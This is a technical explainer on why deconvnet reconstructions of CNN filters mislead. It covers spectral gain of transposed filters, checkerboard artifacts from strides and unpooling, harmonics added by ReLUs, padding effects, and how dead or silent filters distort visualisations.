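A toy example cannot show how far apart weights and signals are in a real network. Kindermans and colleagues tested this on VGG-16, a 16-layer ImageNet classifier. For each neuron, they subtracted an estimate of its signal from its input and measured how well the best linear combination of the remainder could predict the neuron's response. The better the estimate, the less accurate this prediction is. They fitted the estimates on half of the ImageNet training images and the predictors on the other half, and evaluated both on 50,000 images used in neither fit.

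In the first layer, estimates along the direction of the weights removed some of the information, but in higher layers they removed little more than estimates along random directions. Estimates using patterns learned from the data, including the covariance pattern of Haufe and colleagues, removed much more throughout the network.

The learned patterns did well partly because Kindermans and colleagues derived them by minimising the quantity that the test measures. The poor result for the weights is more informative, because the deconvnet uses weights as if they were signal directions, and outside the first layer they were hardly better for that purpose than random weights.

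Their other experiment gave more mixed results. They divided each image into patches of 9×9 pixels, ranked the patches with a heat map based on each estimate, and replaced up to 100 of them with their average colour, starting with the highest-ranked. A better heat map should make the classifier's confidence fall faster. From worst to best, the rankings were based on random order, the covariance pattern, the weights, the unmodified image, and separate patterns for positive and negative responses, which did best by a wide margin. The covariance pattern did worse than the weights here, even though it had done better for single neurons. This experiment tests heat maps for a whole classification, so it is weaker evidence about pictures of individual filters, but it does show that replacing weights with linear patterns doesn't reliably improve results in a network with ReLUs.

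Kindermans and colleagues' own method, PatternNet, replaces the weights with the two-part patterns in the backward pass. These patterns make its reconstructions depend on the training data as well as on the network. That is appropriate for showing a signal, which is a property of the data, but it makes the result a less direct picture of the filter.

### Substitution is the same operation

Rafegas and Vanrell (2015), in *Understanding learned CNN features through Filter Decoding with Substitution*, call the transposed filter "a rough approximation" of the inverse, and the gain of |H|² supports this description. They also criticise the alternatives. Division fails wherever the filter's response is zero, Wiener filters restore images well only for particular filters such as narrow blurs, and the corresponding system of linear equations may have no solution.

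They propose "substitution" instead. This replaces each value in the upper map with a copy of the filter multiplied by that value, and adds the copies where they overlap.

This is a transposed convolution, because multiplying by Wᵀ also adds up scaled copies of the filter. In *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gilbert, Zhang and colleagues (2017) likewise build W from shifted filters and use Wᵀ to return to the input.

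The apparent difference probably comes from the word "convolution". As Rafegas and Vanrell note, most computer vision software slides the filter without flipping it, which mathematicians call correlation. If a programmer uses the same unflipped operation for the backward step, the copies of the filter come out mirrored. The backward step then repeats the shift of each wave instead of reversing it, so features can end up in the wrong place. The size of the gain is still |H|², and the power spectrum of a whole-map reconstruction does not change. Substitution and a correct transposed convolution both avoid the mirroring.

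Their method differs from a deconvnet in other respects. It starts from a filter's weights instead of an activation, uses no rectifier, and enlarges the maps by ordinary interpolation instead of with switches. Each filter therefore gets one picture that does not depend on any input.

Rafegas and Vanrell tested these pictures on LeNet, a small network for recognising handwritten digits. They used each picture as a filter on the original image and compared the result with the response of the network. With bicubic interpolation, the mean squared errors were:

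| Layer | Error |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.002 ± 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.012 ± 0.005 |
| 7 | 0.078 ± 0.056 |

The error grows almost fortyfold from layer 3 to layer 7. LeNet's only ReLU lies between layers 5 and 7, so it may account for part of the last increase, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. The figures measure how well one linear filter approximates several layers, not how accurately an image is reconstructed, and Rafegas and Vanrell give no comparison with an ordinary transposed convolution. The figures are therefore not evidence that substitution is closer to an inverse.

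### When the transpose is nearly an inverse

For a whole bank of filters, the transpose can still be a good approximation to the inverse. It returns the input exactly when WᵀW is the identity matrix. For one input channel and a stride of 1, this means that Σₖ|Hₖ|² equals 1 at every frequency.

Banks of random filters come close to this, apart from an overall scale. If a filter's weights are independent with zero mean and equal variance, the expected value of |H|² is the same at every frequency. A single random filter has an irregular spectrum, but the irregularities average out over many filters. With 100 filters, the summed gain typically varies by about 10% around its mean.

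Gilbert and colleagues turn this idea into a guarantee for one convolutional layer. Their first case, which also covers the ReLU, assumes that WᵀW is the identity and that every filter has a partner with the opposite sign. The ReLU then loses nothing, because whatever it removes from one map appears in the partner's map. In the two-filter example, the ReLU would remove the −2 from the half-differences, and the sum of the projections would be (1, 3, 2, 0). A third filter, (−1, 1)/2, gives 2 at the same position, and adding its projection restores (0, 4, 2, 0). Gilbert and colleagues say that trained filters come in such pairs.

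Their main result is for random filters, allows for max pooling, and assumes the input is a sum of a few filter copies, with each filter used in at most one position. A number δ measures how far Wᵀ is from preserving the energy of such sums. If δ is 0.01, the reconstruction error is at most about 5% of the size of the input. At 0.05 the limit is 28%, and at 0.1 it is 61%. Above about 0.15 the limit exceeds 100%, so it no longer guarantees a better reconstruction than a blank picture. Small values of δ require many input channels or filters that are long relative to the input, so the guarantee is weakest for a single-channel input with very short filters.

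Arora, Liang and Ma (2015), in *Why are deep nets reversible*, start from a hidden layer in which only a few units are active and generate an input from it using the transposed weights, a ReLU and random deletions. They prove that the network's forward pass on this input approximately recovers the hidden layer. This works because the terms that carry a unit's own value always add up, while the terms from other units have random signs and largely cancel.

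The proof guarantees that the generated input produces nearly the right hidden responses. It does not guarantee that the input resembles the photograph from which those responses came, because many different inputs can produce nearly the same responses. The proof also covers only fully connected networks of up to three layers, and its conditions get stricter as layers are added. Arora and colleagues tested networks of up to six layers experimentally and left convolution to future work.

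They do provide some evidence that trained weights can behave like random ones. In a fully connected layer of AlexNet, the 2012 network by Krizhevsky and colleagues, the weights closely fitted a Gaussian distribution, and the singular values of the weight matrix roughly matched those of a random matrix.

Neither result supports reading a picture of one activation as a piece of the input. The conditions of Arora and colleagues require k < t < k², where k is the number of active hidden units and t is the expected number of active inputs, and no t satisfies this when only one unit is active. The bound of Gilbert and colleagues applies to the whole set of maps after pooling. Even if the gains of a filter bank add up to 1, one filter alone returns only its share, |Hₖ|².

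### Trained kernels favour low frequencies

Trained convolutional filters also differ from random ones in a way that affects the spectrum. Frija-Altarac and Toews (2025) examined the 3×3 kernels of VGG-16 and ResNet50, another ImageNet classifier, in *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification*. A kernel here is the part of a filter that applies to one input map. They wrote each kernel as a sum of nine standard patterns from the discrete cosine transform and measured how much of the kernel's energy each pattern held.

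The three smoothest patterns are a constant, a horizontal gradient and a vertical gradient. Together they held 79% of the energy in VGG-16 and 62% in ResNet50. The supplement to *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification* shows that before training, random kernels spread their energy evenly across all the patterns, so these three would hold a third of it.

If energy is spread evenly over the nine patterns, the expected gain is the same at every frequency, because the patterns' gains add up to the same total at each one. Trained kernels put more than an even share of their energy into the three smooth patterns, so the gain of a whole bank should be higher at low frequencies than at high ones. We can make a rough estimate by assuming that the smooth patterns share their part of the energy equally, that the other six share the rest equally, and that the amounts of different patterns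 in a kernel are uncorrelated. Relative to a gain of 1 for the even spread, the gain for VGG-16 is then about 2.4 for a constant input, 1.9 for horizontal waves four pixels long, and 0.34 for the finest checkerboard. For ResNet50, it is about 1.9 for a constant input and 0.59 for the checkerboard.

The gradients keep the middle frequencies strong. They block a constant input completely, so a filter made mostly of gradients responds to edges but not to brightness. The tilt is a prediction for the bank as a whole and is little help in predicting how any one filter behaves.

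Frija-Altarac and Toews also removed the six finer patterns from the trained kernels. Accuracy dropped sharply at first, but after eight passes of further training on ImageNet, both networks recovered to more than 92% of their original accuracy. This shows that the original networks depended on the finer patterns, even though these held a minority of the energy, but that a network can learn to classify well with smooth kernels.

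A low frequency in a first-layer kernel is a low frequency in the photograph. In deeper layers, it is a slow variation across a feature map, which may itself record fine texture. For example, if a first-layer filter responds to thin stripes, a constant kernel above it adds up those responses over a small area. Projecting back through the constant kernel spreads the activation smoothly over the map, and the first-layer filter then turns each value back into thin stripes. The tilt toward low frequencies in deeper kernels therefore does not mean the reconstructed pixels will be smooth.

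## What unpooling, stride and rectification add to the spectrum

In a deconvnet, unpooling, stride and rectification can create frequencies that were not in their input, whereas filtering cannot. Unpooling and stride put zeros between values, and rectification changes the shape of a wave.

### Zero insertion copies the spectrum

For a layer with a stride of 2, the transposed convolution inserts a zero after each value and then applies the filter. Inserting the zeros turns the constant signal (1, 1, 1, 1) into (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0), which is the sum of a constant ½ and a wave that alternates between ½ and −½. The new signal has as much amplitude at the highest possible frequency as at zero frequency.

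Other waves get a copy in the same way. Inserting the zeros is equivalent to stretching the wave to the new length and multiplying it by ½ + ½(−1)ⁿ, where n is the sample number. The constant ½ keeps the wave at half its amplitude, and the alternating part adds an equally strong copy at the mirror-image frequency. With a stride of 2, a 10-hertz wave in a map with 50 samples per second becomes a 10-hertz wave and a 40-hertz wave at 100 samples per second. With a stride of 4 and a map of 25 samples per second, a 10-hertz wave becomes four waves, at 10, 15, 35 and 40 hertz, each with a quarter of the amplitude.

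*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) describes the backward pass through a strided convolution in these terms, and notes that the transposed filter determines how much of the copies remains. When engineers upsample a signal, they apply a low-pass filter after inserting the zeros to remove the copies. A deconvnet instead applies the classifier's own filter, whatever its frequency response. In the 10-hertz example, the averaging filter (1, 1)/2 leaves the 40-hertz copy with about a tenth of the power of the 10-hertz wave, while the difference filter (1, −1)/2 leaves it with nine times as much power as the 10-hertz wave.

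Image generators have the same problem even though their filters are trained to make images. *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images* (2019) points out that a learned upsampling filter is not guaranteed to be low-pass. *Watch your Up-Convolution* (2020) found that, in a simple autoencoder, transposed convolutions added large amounts of high-frequency noise, while upsampling by interpolation left too little power at high frequencies.

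### Irregular switches spread the energy

Unpooling also inserts zeros, but the switches determine where they go. If every maximum was in the first position of its window, the result is the same as for a stride. If the maxima of four windows were in the first, first, second and first positions, unpooling turns (1, 1, 1, 1) into (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0). The table shows how the energy divides among the frequencies in each case.

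| Cycles over the eight samples | Regular switches | Irregular switches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0% | 4% |
| 2 | 0% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 0% | 21% |
| 4 | 50% | 12.5% |

Both arrangements add the same amount of energy outside zero frequency, but the irregular one spreads it across more frequencies. If each switch were independent and equally likely to point to either position, the added power would on average follow sin²(ω/2), rising smoothly from zero at zero frequency to a maximum at the highest frequency. Real switch positions depend on the features of the input, so the added frequencies vary with the photograph or recording.

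When the reconstruction comes from one activation, the effect starts later. A single non-zero value already has equal power at every frequency, and the first unpooling only moves it. The next filter turns it into several neighbouring values, which the second unpooling can move apart.

Two equal, adjacent values in a map with 50 samples per second can be one, two or three samples apart after unpooling in windows of two, which raises the rate to 100 samples per second. At a distance of one sample, their power falls steadily to zero at 50 hertz. At two samples, it is zero at 25 hertz and back to its maximum at 50. At three samples, it is zero at 16.7 hertz and back to its maximum at 33.3. The same weights can therefore produce three different spectra, and a peak at 33 hertz might reflect only the positions of the maxima within the pooling windows.

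### Uneven overlap and checkerboards

After zero insertion, the copies of the filter overlap in the output. With a filter of width 3 and a stride of 2, interior positions alternately receive one and two contributions. For the filter (1, 1, 1) and the map (1, 1, 1, 1), the output is (1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1), even though the map is constant. In two dimensions the counts for rows and columns multiply, so some pixels receive four contributions and others one. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* describes the resulting checkerboard pattern.

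The overlap is uneven whenever the stride does not divide the filter width. The 7×7 first-layer filters in Zeiler and Fergus's network have a stride of 2, so when the whole map is active, pixels away from the border receive between 9 and 16 contributions each.

The number of contributions each position receives is only a rough guide to the alternating pattern, because the weights also matter. With stride 2 and a constant map of ones, a filter (a, b, c) gives a + c at half of the positions and b at the other half. The filter (1, 2, 1) therefore produces no pattern, despite its uneven overlap. The filter (1, 0, 1, 0) has an even overlap but produces alternating values of 2 and 0. The pattern depends on the filter's response at the highest frequency, which is zero for (1, 2, 1) and as large as the response to a constant for (1, 0, 1, 0).

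A generator could avoid checkerboards by learning balanced weights, but *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* reports that networks struggle to do this, and that filters with an even overlap often learn to produce similar patterns. The checkerboards also appeared in untrained generators with random weights. With transposed convolutions in the last two layers, the patterns repeated every two and four pixels. They disappeared when Odena, Dumoulin and Olah instead enlarged the maps by copying neighbouring values before applying an ordinary convolution.

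Similar patterns appear in gradients, which also pass through transposed convolutions. One test used DeepDream, which repeatedly changes an image along the gradient to strengthen a network's responses. The patterns were severe when the network stayed at a fixed position on the image and weaker when it moved at each step. Another test used a generator trained against a discriminator. A stride of 2 in the discriminator's first layer produced strong two-pixel patterns in the generated images, while a stride of 1 left only very mild ones.

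Some of the DeepDream noise was less regular than a checkerboard, and they believed max pooling caused it. That explanation fits the effect of irregular switches, but they did not test it separately.

### What the rectifier adds

The rectifier max(x, 0) is equal to half of x plus half of |x|. For a cosine, the half of x is the original wave at half its amplitude. The absolute value is never negative and repeats twice per cycle, so it adds a constant and waves at even multiples of the original frequency:

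max(cos θ, 0) = 1/π + ½ cos θ + (2/3π) cos 2θ − (2/15π) cos 4θ + …

Half of the remaining energy is at the original frequency, about 41% is in the constant term, and 9% is at twice the original frequency. The higher harmonics together contain less than 1%.

Rectification can also create low frequencies. If the returning signal contains waves of 10 and 13 hertz, both with amplitude 1, they drift in and out of step three times per second. Rectification halves both amplitudes and adds a 3-hertz wave with an amplitude of 0.27. In an EEG reconstruction, this could look like a slow rhythm that was in neither the recording nor the filter.

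The next zero insertion copies the constant to a high frequency. *Upsampling artifacts in neural audio synthesis* (2020) reports the same effect in audio generators, where constant offsets become audible tones at the sampling rate divided by the upsampling factor. According to *Upsampling layers for music source separation* (2021), these tones can be stronger than those from the transposed convolutions.

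With non-overlapping windows, rectification and unpooling give the same result in either order, so both effects occur within a single deconvnet layer. The table shows these effects on a 10 hertz cosine of amplitude 1 in a map sampled at 50 hertz. The amplitudes after rectification differ slightly from those in the series because harmonics above half the sampling rate appear at lower frequencies.

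| Frequency | After rectification | After unpooling with regular switches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 hertz | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 10 hertz | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| 20 hertz | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 30 hertz | – | 0.10 |
| 40 hertz | – | 0.24 |
| 50 hertz | – | 0.16 |

A single frequency has become six before the transposed filter is applied. Finding these six frequencies in a reconstruction therefore does not show that the network uses all of them.

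The gradient's rule at the ReLU has a different effect because it depends on the sign of the forward signal. If the forward signal is a cosine and the returning signal is a positive constant, the gradient's rule produces a square wave, whose harmonics fall off as 1/n, where n is the harmonic's number. The harmonics of a rectified cosine fall off faster, roughly as 1/n². The deconvnet's rule would leave the positive constant unchanged, because it only removes negative values. Measurements of how ReLUs affect the gradient therefore don't directly apply to the deconvnet.

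### Measurements on gradients

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured the frequencies in heat maps that mark the pixels important to a classification. They averaged Fourier amplitudes over 1,000 images for three ImageNet classifiers. Maps from methods that use the gradient had more power at high frequencies than maps from methods that only change the input and observe the output.

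As the gradient passed backwards through ResNet50, its high-frequency power jumped at each max-pooling step and stayed fairly stable between them. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, so training is not needed to produce it. Replacing the max pooling and strided convolutions with average pooling greatly reduced the high frequencies. In the backward pass, average pooling spreads each value evenly over its window, which is the same as inserting zeros and then smoothing.

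Tests on VGG16 gave similar results, and its convolutions even smoothed the gradient between pooling layers. Max pooling with a stride of 1 added less high-frequency power than with a stride of 2, but increasing the stride from 2 to 4 made little difference.

*Bidirectional predictive coding* (2025) replaced max pooling with strided convolutions in networks that reconstruct small photographs from their internal representations, and the checkerboards disappeared. The networks also ran inference for longer during training, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of pooling. It does show that a stride need not leave a visible checkerboard when the backward path is trained to reconstruct images, though a deconvnet has no such training.

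ReLUs also affect the spectrum. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, trained networks of the same design with either ReLUs or a smooth approximation to them. They computed the gradient's expected frequency, the average frequency across the image weighted by power. For a plain convolutional network on Imagenette, a small set of ImageNet photographs, it was 0.390 with ReLUs and 0.202 with the smooth version (values multiplied by 10,000 and averaged over 1,000 images). The change also affected training and the forward pass, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the backward rule.

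Guided backpropagation, which also removes negative signals on the backward pass, provides the closest evidence on the deconvnet's rule. It lowered the expected frequency from 0.390 to 0.300 in the same ReLU network but raised it from 0.263 to 0.294 in a pretrained ResNet50. Removing negative signals evidently doesn't consistently shift the balance toward low or high frequencies, even if it always creates harmonics from a single wave.

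Neither group measured a deconvnet. Their findings on max pooling and stride should largely carry over, because the deconvnet and the gradient handle those steps in the same way. The deconvnet could still gain a different amount of high-frequency power, because the two methods treat the signal differently at the ReLUs before it reaches each pooling layer.

### Are the high frequencies noise?

Muzellec and colleagues regard most of the high-frequency content as noise. They used the gradient to predict how changes to the input would affect the classifier's output, and found that removing high frequencies from the gradient barely increased the prediction error. But only the full gradient is exact for small enough changes, so this test is more informative about larger ones.

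Muzellec and colleagues also filtered the gradient and scored the resulting heat maps by how quickly the classifier's confidence rose or fell as pixels were added or removed in order of importance. For plain gradients in ResNet50, the score improved from 0.18 to 0.28. They had chosen the cut-off frequency to maximise this score, although they used separate images for the final test. A second measure, which compares heat-map values with the effect of removing random sets of pixels, hardly changed (0.40 before and 0.39 after). They argue that this second measure favours high frequencies, which is supported by the scores of random maps (0.31 for high-frequency maps and 0.14 for low-frequency ones).

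Mehrpanah and colleagues take the opposite view, that high frequencies in the gradient reflect the network's real reliance on fine detail. They argue that sharp changes in a network's output produce high spatial frequencies in its gradient when neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, as they are in photographs. Smoothing the gradient would then make the picture clearer, but the picture would describe a different, smoother network.

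Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, show that taking a gradient amplifies high frequencies, just as differentiating sin(ωx) gives ω cos(ωx). Here x is the value of one pixel, and the frequency ω measures how rapidly the output rises and falls as that pixel gets brighter. They warn against confusing this with spatial frequency, which measures how rapidly brightness varies across the image. They find that fine spatial detail also tends to have a high frequency in their sense, but the theorem itself does not explain a checkerboard.

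The two positions are easier to reconcile for a checkerboard in a gradient. An untrained network with strides may really be more sensitive to some pixels than to their neighbours, because more of its units are connected to them. The gradient is then correct, even though the pattern does not come from training. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) makes a similar point about classifiers designed to provide their own pixel-by-pixel explanations. Strided downsampling produces a grid in these explanations because it is part of the calculation they describe.

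This defence does not apply to the deconvnet in general, because its pictures are not derivatives of the response. A high frequency in a picture therefore need not correspond to any sensitivity of the network.

### Padding

Many convolutional layers pad the border of their input with zeros so that the feature map does not shrink. This can create features where there were none. The filter (−1, 2, −1) gives zero everywhere inside the constant input (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). With one zero added at each end, the responses are (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1), because the padding creates a drop in brightness at each edge. Projecting the first response back and discarding the weight that falls on the padding gives (2, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0). This clipped copy of the filter no longer blocks constant signals, so its spectrum differs from the full filter's.

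In the 2021 workshop paper *Debugging the Internals of Convolutional Networks*, Alsallakh, Wang and colleagues demonstrated the effect in trained networks. They gave an object detector random images and averaged the feature maps in each layer. The maps stayed mostly random, but lines appeared near the borders of the deeper ones. They also cite an earlier study in which padding with a mirror image of the border instead of zeros raised a traffic-light detector's average precision from 49.58% to 57%, so these artifacts can affect a network's decisions.

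Padding can also distort the choice of activations to visualise. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) describes a network model of neural activity in which one group of units responded strongly to every stimulus. The group disappeared when the analysis used only the central parts of the feature maps, but the study kept the edge units in its main analysis because they are part of how the network normally operates. In a deconvnet, a strong response at the border may likewise be real but not show what the filter detects elsewhere.

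Some effects of striding remain in the learned weights. Alsallakh and colleagues compared two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on 224×224 images and the other on 225×225 images. At the smaller size, the layers that halve the feature maps' width and height use the padding at the top and left but skip it at the bottom and right. In several of these layers, the average 3×3 kernel was lopsided in the network trained at 224×224 but not in the one trained at 225×225. A deconvnet uses the same kernels at every position, so it can carry this asymmetry into reconstructions far from the border.

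## Filters that do not fire

A deconvnet starts from a filter's positive response, so a filter without one gets a blank picture. In some trained networks, more than half of the filters never respond positively. These filters can still appear in the pictures of other filters, because the deconvnet sends signals back through them.

### How a filter dies

When input values are whole numbers from 0 to 5, the largest weighted sum the earlier filter (−1, 2, −1) can produce is 10, from the patch (0, 5, 0). If training lowers the bias to −11, no patch gives a positive total, so the ReLU outputs zero at every position of every input.

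Further training rarely undoes this. Douglas and Yu (2018), in *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, write the training update for a single unit as

w_new = w + η (d − f(y)) f′(y) x

Here x is the unit's input, y is the weighted sum plus the bias, f is the ReLU, d is the desired output and η is the learning rate. The slope f′(y) is 1 where y is positive and 0 where it is negative. If y is negative for every input, the update is always zero and the weights never change. A convolutional filter uses the same weights at every position and adds up the updates from all of them, so it keeps learning if it fires at even one position in one input.

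In *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, Norton (2026) examines why a unit's total becomes negative for every input. If the inputs to a layer lie close together and far from zero, they usually all fall on the same side of the boundary between firing and not firing, so the unit fires either for every input or for none. In networks that played the video game Pong, between 3 and 6 of the 64 units in one layer were still alive after training. When Norton subtracted the average screen from every screen, between 59 and 63 stayed alive. That layer was fully connected and most comparisons used a single training run, but the argument about the boundary applies to any ReLU.

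Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) point out in *Maxwell's Demon at Work* that live filters can also die by chance, because noisy updates keep moving their weights, while dead filters get no updates that could revive them. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier with 3,904 convolutional filters, on the small photographs in CIFAR-10. The number of inactive filters jumped early in training, few recovered, and more died at high learning rates.

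A filter can also stop firing gradually. Many training methods include a penalty that pulls all weights towards zero. Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018), in *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, argue that a filter that fires on few inputs gets few updates from the data, while the penalty acts at every step and may eventually outweigh those updates.

### Dead, dormant and silent

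With a bias of −9 instead of −11, the same filter fires for only one of the 216 possible patches, (0, 5, 0), so someone who tries a few inputs may never see it fire.

A dead filter gives zero for every input in the data. A silent filter gave zero for the inputs someone tried, and may or may not be dead. Recent work also uses the term "dormant" for units whose average output is very small compared with the rest of their layer. These include all dead units and some that fire weakly or rarely.

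*Load Balancing Neurons* (Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling, 2026) averages a convolutional filter's firing rate over inputs and positions. On a 55×55 map, a filter with a rate of 1% fires at about 30 positions per image on average. It could fire somewhere in nearly every image, or at every position in one image in a hundred and not at all in the rest. To judge how likely a filter is to be silent in a test, we need the share of inputs on which it fires at one or more positions.

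### How many filters are dead

Mehta and colleagues counted a filter as inactive if its largest response over the whole training set was essentially zero. They trained a network with seven convolutional layers and 1,856 filters on CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes). The table compares plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. L2 regularisation adds a term to the gradient that pulls the weights towards zero, while weight decay shrinks them in a separate step. For runs with either penalty, the table shows results at the strength that gave the lowest test error.

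| Training method | Dead, CIFAR-10 | Test error | Dead, CIFAR-100 | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with L2 | 0% | 10.5% | 0% | 37.4% |
| Adam with L2 | 71% | 10.5% | 47% | 36.6% |
| Adam with weight decay | 40% | 11.2% | 3% | 36.2% |
| Adam with no penalty | 3% | 11.0% | 0% | 40.3% |

Mehta and colleagues found that a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 71% dead filters made as few errors as one with none. Setting the dead filters to zero did not affect the test error, so they were surplus capacity. The share of dead filters also depended on the task. It was 70% for rendered objects on a clean background, 57% on a cluttered background, and zero on ImageNet.

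Dead filters can be common in any layer. In the CIFAR-100 network that used Adam and L2, they made up 41% of the first layer, 9% of the third and 67% of the sixth. With SGD and a stronger penalty than in the table, 64% of the filters in the first layer were dead, compared with at most 3% in any other layer.

Networks that keep training on new tasks can end up with more inactive filters. Robine and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 while gradually adding classes, and 50% of its units became dormant. In a smaller network that learned a long series of two-class ImageNet tasks, the first two convolutional layers stayed active while the later ones became almost completely inactive. Both networks also became worse at learning new tasks.

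A low count of live units is still weak evidence that a network performs badly. One of Norton's Pong networks had only three live units in the layer he studied, and it finished with a score of 18.8 out of a maximum of 21. However, networks of this kind took at least 8.9 times as many steps to reach an average score of zero as one whose earlier layers were trained too.

Many filters that are alive fire rarely. *Neural Networks Learn Distance Metrics* (2025) describes a small network in which 33% of the nodes in one layer never fired and 53.5% fired on less than 5% of inputs. That network classified badly, but low rates also occur in networks that classify well. Douglas and Yu measured how often the ReLUs of four image classifiers gave a positive output. In layers without skip connections (shortcuts that carry a signal past a layer), they usually did so less than half the time, and in one layer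 of VGG-16 about 20% of the time.

### Ten inputs are too few

If a filter fires on a share p of inputs, the probability that it fires on none of n randomly chosen inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a filter that fires on 2% of inputs, the probability for ten inputs is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82.

| Share of inputs on which the filter fires | Silent on 10 | Silent on 100 | Silent on 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
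| 2% | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.00003 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.006 | practically 0 |
| 20% | 0.11 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

If a layer has 100 filters that each fire on 2% of inputs, about 82 of them will not fire on any of ten test inputs. So a nearly silent layer, like the last convolutional layer in the EEG network of Truong and colleagues, may have no dead filters.

A filter that fires on 26% of inputs has a 5% chance of not firing on any of ten, so a filter's silence on ten inputs is good evidence only against firing rates above 26%. With 512 inputs, that threshold falls to about 0.6%. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues used 512 training examples, or 2,048 for ImageNet, to decide which filters were dead, and found this sufficient for removing filters during training. Removing a filter that fires on one image in a thousand may reduce accuracy only slightly, but it would be wrong to call that filter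 dead when trying to learn what it responds to.

All these figures are for independent inputs. Ten segments from one person's EEG resemble each other, so they provide less information than ten segments from ten people.

Zeiler and Fergus largely avoid the problem because they search the whole validation set for each filter's strongest responses. A filter that fires on 0.1% of 50,000 images would fire on about 50 of them, more than enough for nine pictures. The risk is greatest when a researcher picks a few inputs at random and projects every filter's response to them.

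### Averaging over a layer

Any average over a layer also depends on how we treat silent filters. Suppose 8 of 100 filters fire, and each of the 8 reconstructions has a power of 4 at 5 hertz and 1 at 20 hertz. The average powers are 4 and 1 if we leave out the silent filters, or 0.32 and 0.08 if we count them as zeros. Counting them divides the power at both frequencies by 12.5, so the ratio between the two stays 4 to 1.

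This changes if we convert the spectra to decibels before averaging. Decibels are logarithmic and zero has no logarithm, so software may replace zero power with a tiny value such as 0.000001, which is −60 decibels. The 8 active filters each show a 6-decibel difference between the two frequencies, and the 92 silent ones show none. The average difference is then about 0.5 decibels, a power ratio of 1.12 to 1. The layer appears to treat both frequencies almost equally, although every filter that fired had four times as much power at 5 hertz.

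Dropping the silent filters leaves a small and unrepresentative group. If the filters vary independently, an average over 8 of them has a standard error about 3.5 times that of an average over 100. The group also favours filters that fire often. Over ten inputs, a filter that fires on half of all inputs is almost certain to fire at least once, while one that fires on 2% has an 18% chance. If the rare filters respond to brief fast bursts and the common ones to slow waves, the average will mostly show slow waves. A difference between two layers may then only reflect which filters happened to fire.

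### Silent filters in the backward pass

A deconvnet returns a blank image when it starts from a filter that did not fire, but the image can still include that filter's pattern when the deconvnet starts from an active unit in the layer above.

Let filter A be (1, 1)/2 and filter B be (1, −1)/2. On the input (1, 5), A's response is 3 and B's is −2, which the ReLU sets to zero. A unit in the next layer has a weight of +1 for each filter and zero bias, so its response is 3, all of it from A.

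To project this response back, the deconvnet multiplies it by the two weights and sends 3 to A and 3 to B. Both values are positive, so the rectifier leaves them unchanged. The transposed filters then return

3 × (1, 1)/2 + 3 × (1, −1)/2 = (3, 0)

The gradient and guided backpropagation, also starting from 3, block the signal at B because B did not fire, and return only A's pattern, (1.5, 1.5). The deconvnet's picture puts everything on the first value, although the second was five times as large in the input. It also has the wrong sign for B's pattern, which it adds even though the input, 3 × (1, 1) − 2 × (1, −1), subtracts it.

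*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proves the general version for a network with one convolutional layer and no pooling. The deconvnet adds up the patterns of all lower filters with a positive weight to the chosen output, whether or not they fired. The other two methods include only filters that fired.

The effect on the frequencies can be large. A and B are the averaging and difference filters, whose gains add to 1 at every frequency. If B is dead, a projection of the whole layer starts from a blank map for B and keeps A's tilt towards low frequencies, which correctly shows what the layer has lost. But in the example above, the picture of the unit in the next layer is (3, 0), which has equal power at all frequencies because only one value is non-zero. The deconvnet therefore makes the unit appear to favour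 no frequency, although it receives only averages.

### Weights that nothing has trained

The next layer's weight for a dead filter determines how much of the filter appears in such a picture. In Douglas and Yu's update rule, the change in a weight is proportional to the input it multiplies. A dead filter always outputs zero, so the data never change that weight after the filter dies. If the filter was dead from the start, the weight keeps its random initial value. When that value is positive, the deconvnet draws the filter's pattern in proportion to it.

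Weight decay can remove the patterns that dead filters leave in a visualisation. If each step multiplies the weights by 0.9999, a weight with no updates from the data falls to 37% of its size after 10,000 steps and below 1% after 50,000. A dead filter's own weights shrink in this way. Robine and colleagues found evidence of this on CIFAR-100, using the same weight decay for all eight training methods. The networks with the most dormant units ended with the smallest weights (rank correlation −0.95). Visualisations of a network trained for long enough with weight decay should therefore show little of its dead filters. Filters that are alive but silent on the chosen input keep their full weights, so their patterns can still appear.

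### Tied switches

Max pooling blocks many of these false contributions, because whenever a window contains a positive response, the switch points to a position that fired. It does not block them when every response in the window is zero, as in the earlier two-layer example.

Windows that contain only zeros are common. If each position has an independent 20% chance of firing, 41% of 2×2 windows are all zeros. Neighbouring responses in real feature maps tend to be similar, which raises the share further. A dead filter outputs zero everywhere, so the values in every window are tied.

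If the software breaks ties by choosing the first position, the values it returns through a dead filter lie on a regular grid. This copies every frequency in the signal to higher ones, as a stride does, so a dead filter can add a fine grid as well as its own pattern. Nie and colleagues suggest that mismatches between the chosen positions and those that fired might explain the texture-like artifacts in deconvnet pictures, but they did not test ties separately.

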